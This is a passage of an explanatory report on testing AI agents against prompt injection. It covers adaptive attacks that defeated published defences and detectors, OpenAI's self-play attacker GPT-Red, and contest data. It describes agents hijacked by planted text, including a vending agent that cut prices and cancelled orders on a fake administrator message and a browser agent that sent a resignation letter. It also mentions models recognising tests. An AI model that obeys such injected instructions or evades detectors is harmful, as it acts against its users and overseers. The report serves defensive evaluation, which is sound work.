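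The average success rate of these attacks rose from 57% to 80% over 25 repeats. The script attack, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer, had a high success rate. The ransom attack had a low success rate and takes many more steps, but CAISI argues that it still deserves attention because a success would be very damaging.

The 81% shows that the new version of Sonnet had a serious weakness, but it doesn't establish a regression without a run of the new attacks on the older version, which might have done just as badly.

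### Twelve defences that had looked strong

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Three of the defences add instructions or markers to the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four are detectors that classify text as safe or hostile, and two rely on a secret that the attacker supposedly doesn't know. For each defence, the researchers chose the gradient, search, reinforcement-learning or human attack they thought most likely to work. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the study at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

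The table shows the results on 80 AgentDojo scenarios with two models, both now old. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo. Each cell gives the share of scenarios in which the fixed attack succeeded, then the share in which the search succeeded.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% / 100% | 0% / 75% |
| Spotlighting (markers around text) | 28% / 99% | 0% / 47% |
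| Repeating the user's request | 21% / 95% | 0% / 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% / 90% | 0% / 81% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% / 71% | 0% / 49% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% / 94% | 0% / 75% |
| Model Armor (Google's detector) | 28% / 90% | 0% / 56% |
| MELON (second run as a check) | 0% / 89% | 0% / 71% |

A regression suite built on the fixed attack would have reported 0% for every version of the GPT-5 Mini agent, including the one with no defence, so it could not have detected that someone had switched off a defence.

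Protect AI's detector and PIGuard also each reduced the share of legitimate tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%, so part of PIGuard's better result may come from blocking too much.

The MELON defence runs the agent twice on the same material, once normally and once with a harmless request to summarise it. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, MELON treats the material as containing an injection. On Llama 3.3 70B, the attacking program's search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about MELON, because some attacks happened to work only in the normal run. When given a description of MELON, the program wrote attacks designed to work only in that run and succeeded in 95%.

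Part of the gap between the fixed attack and the search comes from the number of tries. The search had up to 800 in each scenario and needed only one success. An attack that never adapts, with independent tries and only a 0.2% chance of success on each, would break about 80% of scenarios in 800 tries. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by giving two attackers the same number of tries, using direct injections against a GPT-5-series model. The attacker that could see the result of each try before writing the next succeeded more often than the one making independent tries, and its lead grew with the number of tries.

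Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, reached a similar conclusion seven months before Nasr and colleagues. They tested eight defences on agents built on two small open models, and their adaptive attacks beat each one more than 50% of the time. Plain injections had initially worked on one of these agents in only 9% of cases.

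The attacks used gradients and, against defences that included a detector, optimised the text both to hijack the agent and to evade the detector. With the weaker of the two agents, Protect AI's detector caught 61% of the plain injections but only 1% of the adapted ones. Zhan and colleagues also tried each adapted attack against the other defences, and it usually worked best against the one it was made for.

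The experiments by Zhan and colleagues are limited because they used 100 cases, tested each defence alone, and gave the attacker full access to the models and detectors. They defeated Protect AI's detector and the repeated user request using gradients on small models, but Nasr and colleagues also defeated both, using a search without access to the weights. These failures are therefore hard to blame on one unrealistic method.

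### An attacker trained by practice

OpenAI has built an attacker on a much larger scale. GPT-Red is a version of GPT-5.5 that the company trained, through self-play, to find prompt injections. In self-play, an attacking model and several defending models train at the same time:

1. The program picks a task for a defending model and a harmful goal, and chooses one place the attacker may edit, such as an email body or a section of a web page.
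2. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the defending model, observes the results and submits its best one.
3. The program rejects the attack if it breaks the rules, for instance by changing something that an outsider couldn't reach.
4. If the attack is valid, the defending model continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defending model earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
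5. The program adjusts both models and repeats the process.

As the defending models improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, so GPT-Red has to find new ones. Wallace and colleagues used many defending models because an attacker trained against only one tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks. The training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an earlier, smaller-scale attacker of this kind that helped the company find and patch vulnerabilities in its browser agent.

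OpenAI's announcement of its new red-teaming system, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the system found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a red-teaming competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Part of GPT-Red's strength comes from being able to test attacks on the target. Ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and did much better once it could try out drafts. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it never considers.

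In another test, GPT-Red attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, taking orders and setting prices. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation of it. It then used its attack on the live agent, sending a message falsely labelled as coming from a trusted administrator. In response, the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

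Fifty cents was the lowest price the system allowed. The test therefore showed how much harm an attacker could do within that limit, but not whether GPT-Red could break it. A limit based on what each item cost would have been more useful.

### The model that trained against its attacker

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. By OpenAI's own measurements, the resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. This is good evidence that the training worked, but because the model had trained on attacks from the same attacker, it is much weaker evidence that the model would resist an attacker with a different style.

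Results were weaker on harder tests. Wallace and colleagues kept GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and some entire types of task, out of the training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of those attacks, depending on the test. Some of the failures may be grading errors, because the tests contain ambiguous cases. When GPT-Red made new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded.

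An outside test produced a much higher figure. In the Trajectory Labs experiment, which Anthropic paid for, indirect injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of attempts when its coding agent had full access and no reviewer. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because these attacks came from a different source and were hidden in files and web pages instead of the user's message. Coding was also one of the task types OpenAI left out of the injection training, which may explain some of the difference. For a company choosing a model for a coding agent, the 19.03% is more useful than the 0.05%.

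GPT-Red's tests also leave out most of an agent's gates. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their success rates in the competition scenarios are higher than a real attacker's would be, because the tests ran without the safeguards that surround the model in a product.

### How much access does the attacker need?

One objection to adaptive tests is that they give the attacking program much more information than an outsider would have. GPT-Red sometimes had access to the defending model's full record of a run, and often to the probabilities that model assigned to each token. Nasr and colleagues gave their search each detector's verdict and confidence score. Someone who emails the office assistant gets none of this and usually learns only whether the price list arrived.

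Access to a model's weights seems to add little, since the search did so well without it. Knowledge of the defence helps more, but the search still beat MELON in 76% of scenarios without it. Most of all, an attacker seems to need practice on the target model or one very like it. Hofer and colleagues tested GCG attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B against models from other companies. Fewer than 2% succeeded against GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. They didn't test whether attacks in ordinary language carry over better, but this seems likely, because there is no reason for gibberish tuned to one model to affect another.

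An attacker who can't buy the office assistant itself can often rent the model it runs on and practise on a rough copy of the assistant. An injection developed this way may hijack the model, but the attacker won't have tested it against the company's gate.

Nasr and colleagues justify giving the attacker generous access on the grounds that computer security testers normally assume the attacker knows the design. They want to measure how strong the defence is, and a defence that works only while its design stays secret may fail as soon as somebody describes it online.

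The company can measure how much the assistant's safety depends on keeping the gate's rules secret by running the same attacker twice, once with the full log, including the gate's decisions, and once with only what an outsider would see, such as the messages that reach the outside address. If the attacker succeeds in 12 of 30 scenarios with the log and 2 without it, the assistant is fairly safe from strangers today but would be much less safe against a former employee who knew the rules.

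Needing many tries also makes an attacker easier to notice. Against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, the search typically needed 58 tries for its first success, counting only the scenarios it broke. Against a live company, that would mean sending 58 strange emails, any of which might raise an alert. An attacker can avoid this by doing most of the trying on a copy of the system.

### Rules that wording cannot change

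The defences in these two studies all depended on a model or detector responding correctly to hostile text, which an attacker can keep changing. None was a fixed rule about which tool calls may go ahead. The office assistant's address rule is fixed, so rewording the email has no effect on it. The rule also gives a search program less feedback, because every attempt to send an attachment to an outside address fails in the same way and none looks closer to success than another.

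Some designs go further and prevent untrusted text from influencing the agent's choice of actions. In a plan-then-execute agent, the model commits to a sequence of tool calls before it reads any outside content. If the office assistant were asked to summarise the mail and send the summary to the manager, it would fix those two steps in advance, and the outsider's email could no longer add a search for the price list. The email could still put something false in the summary. Nasr and colleagues left such defences out of their search tests because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. *Learning to Inject* (2026), which trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, also excludes them from its scope.

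These designs limit what the agent can do. For example, an assistant asked to deal with the to-do items in an employee's mail can't plan the job without reading the mail. *Learning to Inject* argues that such designs give up the flexibility that makes agents useful. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports a modest loss for CaMeL, a system that takes the plan from the user's request and checks each tool call against a policy. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without defences. But AgentDojo contains few open-ended jobs like the to-do list, and Nasr and colleagues recommend testing these defences on scenarios where the agent's next step depends on what it reads.

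Defences that enforce rules outside the model have had fewer adaptive tests than those that depend on the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that researchers mostly evaluate these external defences on fixed benchmarks, as they once did with the defences that later failed. The resulting low attack success rates cover only attacks that existed before the defence did. A rule may well hold up better than a detector against adaptive attacks, but a fixed benchmark can't establish that.

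An attacker adapting to a rule has to look for actions the rule doesn't cover, such as pasting the price list or sharing it by link. A tester can search for these by assuming that the injection has already worked. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* includes such an attacker, one who has compromised the model itself. For the office assistant, the tester could replace the model with a program that tries every tool, with every combination of recipient and content, to get the price list out. This takes less work than writing persuasive emails, and its results last longer. Once the company closes a gap the program has found, no rewording of the email will reopen it, whereas a detector retrained to catch one attack may still miss the next version.

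### Comparing versions when the attacker changes too

Regression testing depends on running the same test on every build, but an adaptive attacker changes its attacks for each one. If the attacker breaks 6 scenarios in March and 12 in April, the assistant may have become weaker, or the attacker may have become stronger or luckier.

The choice of attacking model alone can produce a much larger change than that. Hofer and colleagues ran the same search against GPT-5 with two models writing the attacks. When each attack had to work across many tasks, those written by GPT-5-mini succeeded 0.4% of the time and those written by GPT-5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. A company that upgraded its attacker in the same way between releases would see the success rate rise almost twelvefold, even if its assistant had not changed.

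The company can deal with this by running the attacker on both the last release and the new build, with the same attacking model, instructions, scoring and number of tries. When it upgrades the attacker, it should first run the old and new versions on the same release to learn how much of any change in results comes from the upgrade. It should expect stronger attackers to find more, and keep the old attacker for as long as the provider offers its model.

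Luck is hard to remove from the results of an adaptive search, because the search depends on its early guesses. Nasr and colleagues found that results varied a great deal between runs. In the study by Hofer and colleagues, attacks on GPT-5 from four separate searches succeeded 4.7% of the time on average, but at least one attempt worked in 30% of the scenarios. Two searches against the same unchanged assistant could therefore succeed in quite different scenarios.

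With 30 scenarios, one search per build is rarely enough to show whether the defence has become weaker. Suppose the defence holds in 8 scenarios on the last release but fails in them on the new build, while the reverse happens in 2 others. The exact McNemar test gives a *p*-value of 0.11, so chance could easily explain the difference. Running the adaptive test three times on each build would help, but the assistant's runs would cost about $2,900, and the attacker's model would cost extra. Few companies would pay that every night, but it is reasonable before a major release.

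The number of tries before the first success can reveal a change that the success rate misses. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Protect AI's detector only reduced the search's success from 100% to 90% of scenarios, but it raised the typical number of tries from 13 to 30. If this figure leaves out the scenarios that never broke, it can wrongly suggest that a defence made attacks easier. With GPT-5 Mini, the search broke fewer scenarios when the user's request was repeated, but the typical number of tries also fell, from 58 to 38, possibly because the scenarios that stopped breaking were those that used to take the most tries. Counting every unbroken scenario as "more than 800" tries avoids this.

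The company should also replay the attacks from each build on the other, because replaying only the old attacks can make the new build look stronger than it is. Suppose the attacker breaks 12 of the 30 scenarios on the old build, and only 4 of those 12 attacks still work on the new one. If a fresh search on the new build also breaks 12 scenarios, and only 4 of its attacks work on the old build, then the two builds are about equally weak. Most of the attacks work only on the build they were developed against. Zhan and colleagues saw the same pattern across defences.

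Wallace and colleagues made a fuller version of this comparison during GPT-Red's training. They tested attackers saved at different stages against defending models from earlier and later stages. Later attackers did better against almost every defending model, which suggests that GPT-Red was improving in general and not just against its latest opponent. A company that keeps its old attackers and old releases can build a similar grid. If a new build does worse than the last release against every attacker in the grid, a change in the attacker can't explain the decline.

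Replaying a new attack on the current version also helps the company decide whether to release a new build. Suppose that, the day before a release, the adaptive test finds a new way to steal the price list. If the attack works only on the new build, that build has introduced a weakness, and delaying it protects the staff. If the attack works on both versions, a delay doesn't help, because the staff are already using an assistant with the same weakness. The company then needs to fix the current version's gate that day.

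## How does a suite go stale, and how is it renewed?

After the company closes a gap that the adaptive attacker found, it adds the successful attack to the nightly suite. A growing suite can still become a poor test. The model may improve until nearly every attack in it fails, developers may adjust the gate until it stops those attacks and few others, or the attacks may end up in the model's training data. The blocked rate rises towards 100% in all three cases, so the company needs other evidence to tell which has happened.

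### When almost every attack fails

A benchmark is saturated when so few attacks succeed that it no longer separates one version from another. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that its latest models had saturated the commonly used tests of robustness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 97% on several of OpenAI's own benchmarks for indirect injection in developer tools and browsing. Benchmarks with scores this high are poor at comparing models, but the model may still be unsafe, since a 3% failure rate would be worse than the office assistant's 2%.

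The same summer, Anthropic replaced its Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which Gray Swan had built from contest attacks. Anthropic was already using the benchmark in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025. By June 2026, Claude models had scored near the maximum for several releases. The Opus 5 card confirms that Anthropic has retired the benchmark because it provided little signal for comparing successive models.

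The replacement is the newer Gray Swan benchmark, on which attackers broke Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. The rates for other companies' models range from 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark to 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic's recent models are much closer together, between 2.0% and 5.9%, so the company may need another replacement fairly soon.

Improvements take more attempts to detect when the attack success rate is already low. By the formula for comparing two versions, a tester needs about 200 attempts per version to detect a fall from 20% to 10%, but about 9,400 to detect a fall from 0.5% to 0.25%.

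A saturated suite can still catch regressions, since an old attack that starts working again is easy to notice. For this, the suite needs attacks that still work on an older model or with the gate off.

### When developers tune to the tests

A defence can come to fit its tests too closely even when everyone uses the suite as intended. Each time the nightly run fails, a developer reads the trace and changes the gate or the system prompt until the attack stops working. After six months, the team has shaped the defences around the suite's 600 attacks, and the blocked rate is a poor guide to how well they stop any others.

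Public data can cause the same problem. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes a contest in which participants attacked a simulated email assistant whose defences they knew. Microsoft offers the resulting data for evaluating existing defences and developing new ones. If a team develops and evaluates a defence with the same attacks, the defence will look stronger than it is.

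A held-out set, which the people tuning the defence never see, can reveal this. Suppose the company wrote 1,200 attacks in January and randomly put half of them in a held-out set.

| Successful attacks | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' set | 30 of 600 (5.0%) | 3 of 600 (0.5%) |
| Held-out set | 31 of 600 (5.2%) | 25 of 600 (4.2%) |

Attack success fell by 90% on the developers' set but by only about a fifth on the held-out set, and the smaller drop could easily be chance. Most of the improvement is therefore specific to the attacks the developers saw. The January results show that the two sets were about equally hard to begin with. Without those results, the gap in July could just mean that the held-out attacks were better.

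However, splitting individual attacks at random can hide tuning. If a program wrote ten rewordings of one trick and five went into each set, a gate tuned to the first five will probably stop the others too. Holding out whole techniques, or attacks by a different author, is a harder test. For example, Dingeto and Leeney's gate caught a smaller share of attacks by models that hadn't written any of its training attacks.

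Developers can also tune to the held-out set if they read its traces. To prevent this, the company can run the set once a quarter and give developers only the totals. If a held-out attack steals the price list, somebody still has to fix the cause, and that attack then belongs in the developers' set.

### When the attacks reach the training data

The company doesn't control what its model trains on. In the card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes a crawler that collects training text from public websites, and a published attack suite is also public text. A model that trained on the suite's files could learn to resist those particular texts without getting better at resisting others.

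The model might also recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, although this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

A tester can check for contamination by rewriting the suite, keeping each attack's technique, goal and position but changing the names, the wording and the surrounding mail. If the originals succeed much less often than the rewritten versions, the model may have trained on them. The rewritten attacks could also be stronger, so the tester should run both versions on a model that predates the suite.

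Publication dates help too. Opus 5's knowledge ends in May 2026, so a suite that first appeared in June is unlikely to have influenced it. Authors can also put a canary, a unique random string, in every file of a suite. If a model can complete the string from its first half, it has almost certainly trained on the file, though it may have done so even if it can't.

Keeping the suite private avoids most of these problems. Anthropic says it does not train its models on its 129 browser test environments. The office assistant's suite is private too, unless the provider trains on its customers' traffic, so the company should check whether its contract allows this.

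A gap between the developers' set and the held-out set could come from tuning or contamination. To find out which, the company can run both sets with its gate off and a plain system prompt. If the gap disappears, the company's tuning caused it, but if it remains, the cause is probably in the model.

### Thousands of attacks, a few tricks

Even a newly generated suite can be a poor test if most of its attacks are versions of the same one. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both use reinforcement learning. They ran each tool against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks and saved every attack that worked. They then retrained the model to resist one collection or the other, and tested each retrained version on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks it hadn't trained on, two of which could adapt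 over about 250 tries.

| | RL-Hammer | PISmith |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken at least once | 33.39% | 68.75% |
| Working attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 |
| Test tasks hijacked after retraining, by the most successful attack | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence. The rates are high partly because the tasks were hard. According to Zorz, the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already worked against the unprotected model.

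The sample is also small. Fisher's exact test on 19 and 11 tasks out of 40 gives a *p*-value of about 0.10, so the difference could be due to chance. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second training method and a second model, for four settings in all. PISmith's collection gave the worse result in three of them, but apart from the 19 against 11, the differences were only one or two tasks (11 against 10, 8 against 6, and 5 against 6 in the setting where PISmith did better). The study shows that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but it is much weaker evidence that larger collections tend to make defences worse.

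He and colleagues think that the tools got stuck on a few techniques. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning rewards by reusing that trick on other tasks. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it met the variety requirement by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

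To test their explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out the details of the task. A program reduced these descriptions to a short list of techniques. A language model then rated how well the list explained attacks from outside the collection, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. For attacks on Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 as its collection grew, and PISmith's stopped improving after the second of nine checks. He and colleagues also built a tool that gets an extra reward for using a new technique, and it reached about 0.60.

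The new tool also collected the most attacks, 8,299. The model retrained on them, using the same training method as in the table, was hijacked in at most 8 of the 40 tasks. A large collection can therefore work well if it is varied. But the three collections differed in other ways, and nobody has checked the language model's ratings against human ones. He and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that repeated techniques are the only cause of the weaker defences.

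Their experiment was about training, but repetition causes a similar problem in testing. Suppose the office assistant's 600 attacks use four techniques.

| Technique | Attacks | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the user's task is finished | 450 | 0 |
| Poses as an item on a to-do list | 90 | 0 |
| Poses as a message from an administrator | 30 | 0 |
| Poses as a correction to an earlier email | 30 | 12 |

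The overall attack success rate is 2%, but the last technique works 40% of the time. If the company added another 600 attacks of the first kind and they all failed, the overall rate would fall to 1% without any change in the assistant. The company should therefore report the number of techniques its suite covers and the success rate for each, along with the number of attacks.

It can also list where each attack enters (an email, a shared document or a calendar invitation) and how the data leaves (an attachment, the text of a message or a link). With four techniques, that makes 36 combinations, and a grid shows which ones nobody has tested. When a new attack from outside fits none of the techniques, the list needs another row, and if this happens often, the suite has fallen behind.

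### From an attack to a test

OpenAI, for example, used new attacks to improve the defences of its Atlas browser agent, in work it described in December 2025. Its automated attacker found one attack in which an email in the user's inbox told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation instead.

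OpenAI retrains the agent against each new class of attack, giving priority to attacks that currently work. One retrained version had reached all Atlas users by December. OpenAI also uses records of successful attacks to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's context and other safeguards. If it sees outsiders using a new technique, it can imitate that technique and put it through the same process.

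The December post doesn't give success rates before and after the update, but OpenAI's GPT-Red announcement does for a later case. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of direct injections called "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, which succeeded over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Because OpenAI trains its models on attacks from GPT-Red and its predecessors, the drop mainly shows that OpenAI can greatly reduce a known weakness.

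The company with the office assistant can't retrain its model, but it can turn each incident into a test. One such incident might be an outsider's email getting the assistant to share the price list by link.

1. **Reproduce the attack.** The tester copies the configuration and the hostile email into the test environment and replaces any real customer data with invented data. The tester then runs the attack enough times to learn how often it works.

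2. **Cut it down.** The tester removes other emails, tools and sentences one at a time, and puts back anything the attack needs. If the attack normally works half the time, it will fail five times in a row by chance only 3% of the time, so five runs per cut are usually enough. The short version is cheaper to run and shows what the attack depends on.

3. **Define success by the harm.** The test should fail if the price list leaves the company by any route, and not only if the assistant creates that particular link.

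4. **Write variants.** One might use different wording, another might put the attack in a shared document, and a third might ask for an attachment. Somebody other than the developer fixing the gate should write a few more for the held-out set.

5. **Run the test on both versions.** The attack should work on the old version and fail on the fixed one. If it never worked on the old version in the test environment, its failure on the new one says nothing about the fix.

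The tester should also keep the full-length original and run it occasionally, since some attacks may work only in a crowded mailbox.

### New attacks from outside

Public contests can add kinds of attack that a company's own incidents and attacking program won't produce, including some its staff wouldn't think of. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground* offers new challenges every Wednesday, including indirect injections. According to Gray Swan, an earlier contest, in which participants broke agents more than 62,000 times, also introduced new scenarios in waves.

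In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform, the Arena, with a $300,000 indirect-injection contest that has new scenarios due each week until 2 November (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes.

The old format became outdated as the targets changed. When the first Arena opened in September 2024, most targets were chatbots, and skilled contestants could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, because the contestant may have to plant text on a web page or in a forum. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. The new Arena therefore offers beginners' challenges and training certificates.

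Contests can reveal differences between models that an old benchmark no longer shows. For the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a one-week contest with 11 new scenarios and hid the models' names from the contestants. Attack success rates ranged from 0.19%, for both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, to 14.29%, for the most vulnerable model.

But contests take time to organise, and Anthropic published the Opus 5 card before that model's contest was ready. Also, if the sponsors train on a contest's attacks, those attacks will be a less independent test of their next models.

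### Moving old tests out of the way

Adding new attacks makes the nightly run longer unless some old ones are removed. The company can move an attack to a weekly run if it has failed every night for three months and other attacks in the nightly suite use the same technique. Since the nightly test covers two builds at 8 cents a run, moving 200 attacks saves $32 a night. Over a month with 22 nightly runs and four weekly ones, this saves $576 after paying for the weekly runs, enough for 7,200 runs of newer attacks. However, a regression that lets one of the moved attacks succeed might go unnoticed for a week.

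Some attacks can move to the commit test, which takes even less compute. If an attack has always ended in the same forbidden tool call, the company can add that call to the test's recorded calls and run the full attack only before each release. The company should delete an attack only if it has become impossible, for instance because the tool it used no longer exists.

The held-out set needs replacing gradually. Each quarter, the company could move 150 of its 600 held-out attacks to the developers' set and replace them with new ones from contests, incidents and adaptive searches. The other 450 carry over from the previous quarter, so they still allow a direct comparison between releases.

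### Keeping the trend readable

When the suite changes, the attack success rate will probably change even if the assistant hasn't. The company can separate the effect of the new suite from changes in the assistant by running the old and new suites on the same version. For example, if it introduces a harder suite in July, it can also run that suite on the March release.

| Release | Old suite | New suite |
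|---|---|---|
| March | 2.0% | 9.0% |
| July | 0.5% | 6.0% |
| October | Not run | 4.0% |

On the new suite, the rate fell by a third, but a manager who saw only 0.5% for July and 4.0% for October would think attacks had become eight times as likely to succeed. A chart should show the two suites as separate lines that overlap in March and July.

October's result can't be converted to the old scale, because the earlier months in the table give different conversions. The July results imply that 4.0% on the new suite equals about 0.3% on the old one, while the March results imply about 0.9%. Changing a test can also reverse the order of two models. Anthropic tests whether models with reduced safety training can run an online influence campaign, and it made this test harder for the Opus 5 card. In the voter-suppression scenario, Opus 4.8 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the old version but lower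 on the new one.

Without an overlap, a change in the test can look like a change in the model. In the Sonnet 5 card, Opus 4.8 refused 95.24% of malicious coding requests. In the Opus 5 card, 24 days later, Opus 5 refused 89.00%, which looks like a clear decline. But that card also has a new figure for Opus 4.8, 89.42%, and Anthropic attributes such differences to updates to its evaluations. By the new figures, the two models are almost equal. (The results for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 are identical in both cards, so it isn't clear what the update changed.)

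When Anthropic replaced the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, it reported results on both the old and new benchmarks in the Sonnet 5 card. Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on both. However, Anthropic warns that the two models aren't directly comparable on the new benchmark, because contestants developed its attacks against a group of models that included Sonnet 4.6 but not Sonnet 5. Attacks tend to work best on the models they were developed against, so this may explain part of Sonnet 5's advantage.

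The same could be true of the office assistant's results. If the company developed its new suite by attacking the July release, July's 6.0% is probably too high compared with October's 4.0%, and some of the improvement may not be real. The March release is a better reference point if nobody used it to develop the attacks.

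## What does a blocked rate say about real adversaries?

A stable suite shows the company whether its office assistant is getting weaker against a known set of attacks. Customers and managers usually want to know something else. If the company tells them that 588 of its 600 attacks failed, most will take this to mean that 98 of the next 100 hostile emails will fail too. That conclusion depends on several assumptions:

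- Outsiders use the same kinds of attack as the suite, in about the same proportions.
- They know about as much as the suite's authors did, and try about as often.
- They face the configuration that the company tested.
- Every success does about the same damage. (This matters only to a reader who takes 98% to mean that the defences prevent 98% of the harm.)

### A test with the wrong mix of attacks

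In 1998 and 1999, the US defence research agency DARPA paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to compare intrusion detection systems, programs that monitor a network for signs of a break-in. The laboratory simulated an air force base's network and generated ordinary traffic. In the 1998 test, it inserted about 300 attacks over ten weeks.

In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh (2000) found no sign in the public record that the laboratory had tried to make its mix of attacks realistic. The laboratory used 64 probes, which scan for weak points, and 114 attacks in which an ordinary user tries to gain administrator privileges, although probes were by far the most common kind of attack on real networks. McHugh concluded that a system's overall detection rate was very unlikely to match its performance in the field. The laboratory's staff had also played down the overall rate, but DARPA wanted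 a single number for comparing systems.

The mix of attacks can greatly change the share that a detector catches. Suppose a detector catches 95% of probes and 50% of everything else. It would catch 59% of the laboratory's attacks, about a fifth of which were probes. On a network where nine in ten attacks are probes, it would catch about 91%, but it would still miss half of the serious attacks.

The ordinary traffic was also questionable. McHugh estimated that the simulated base, which supposedly had hundreds of workstations, carried a few tens of kilobits per second, while a single university building with about 100 workstations averaged 500. Real networks also carry a lot of harmless but malformed traffic that looks like an attack, and he found no evidence that the simulation included any. The false-alarm rates were therefore as doubtful as the detection rates. If an office assistant is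 tested on a small, tidy mailbox, its false-alarm rate is doubtful for the same reason.

McHugh wrote that the artificial setting might or might not have affected the results, and that the testers had to show that it hadn't, for example with a pilot study.

The office assistant's attackers can also change the mix of techniques. In the earlier example of 600 attacks using four techniques, posing as a correction to a previous email worked 40% of the time and the other three never worked. The 98% blocked rate applies only if attackers keep using the techniques that fail. An outsider who discovers which one works will stop using the other three, and the blocked rate will drop to 60%.

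### What 464 contestants found

The largest public record of people attacking agents through planted text comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan ran it with several AI companies and the British and American government institutes, and Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 were for agents that use tools such as email, 15 for coding agents, and 8 for agents that operate a graphical interface. Excluding exact duplicates, the 464 contestants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded.

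The contestants broke every model. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which now have successors. But a blocked rate of 99.5% didn't mean that Opus 4.5 was safe in 99.5% of situations. In about 12,000 attempts, contestants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. They broke Gemini in all 37. (The published rates leave out four scenarios from a trial round.)

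Anthropic proposed the contest, and its models did best. However, each contestant saw the models under random names, so they couldn't deliberately go easier on one company's.

The rates depend on which attempts the organisers counted. Contestants could try an attack, read the agent's response, and then decide whether to submit the attempt for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 12.8% of submitted attempts but 3.2% of all attempts. Dziemian and colleagues use all attempts, which is closer to what an attacker would experience.

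In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid it from the user in its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also passed the check on the final answer, so its published rate was 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, fewer than a quarter passed that check, so it carried out the harmful action about four times as often as its published 0.5%. The company with the office assistant would count all of these actions as thefts, whether or not the assistant mentioned them.

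For every model, successes grew roughly in line with attempts. They would have become rarer as the contest went on if the contestants had been using up a small stock of weaknesses. But the 8,648 successes don't necessarily represent 8,648 different weaknesses, because the organisers removed only exact copies. A contestant with a working attack could change a few words and succeed again. One contestant wrote 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on 9 models.

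Skill varied a lot too, which makes the averages hard to interpret. In a hypothetical contest, 95 beginners make 100 attempts each and succeed 1% of the time, while 5 experts make 500 attempts each and succeed 12% of the time. Together they succeed in 395 of 12,000 attempts, or 3.3%. A company worried about a serious attacker needs to know the experts' rate, which an average over all attempts doesn't show.

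### Were the contestants stronger than real attackers?

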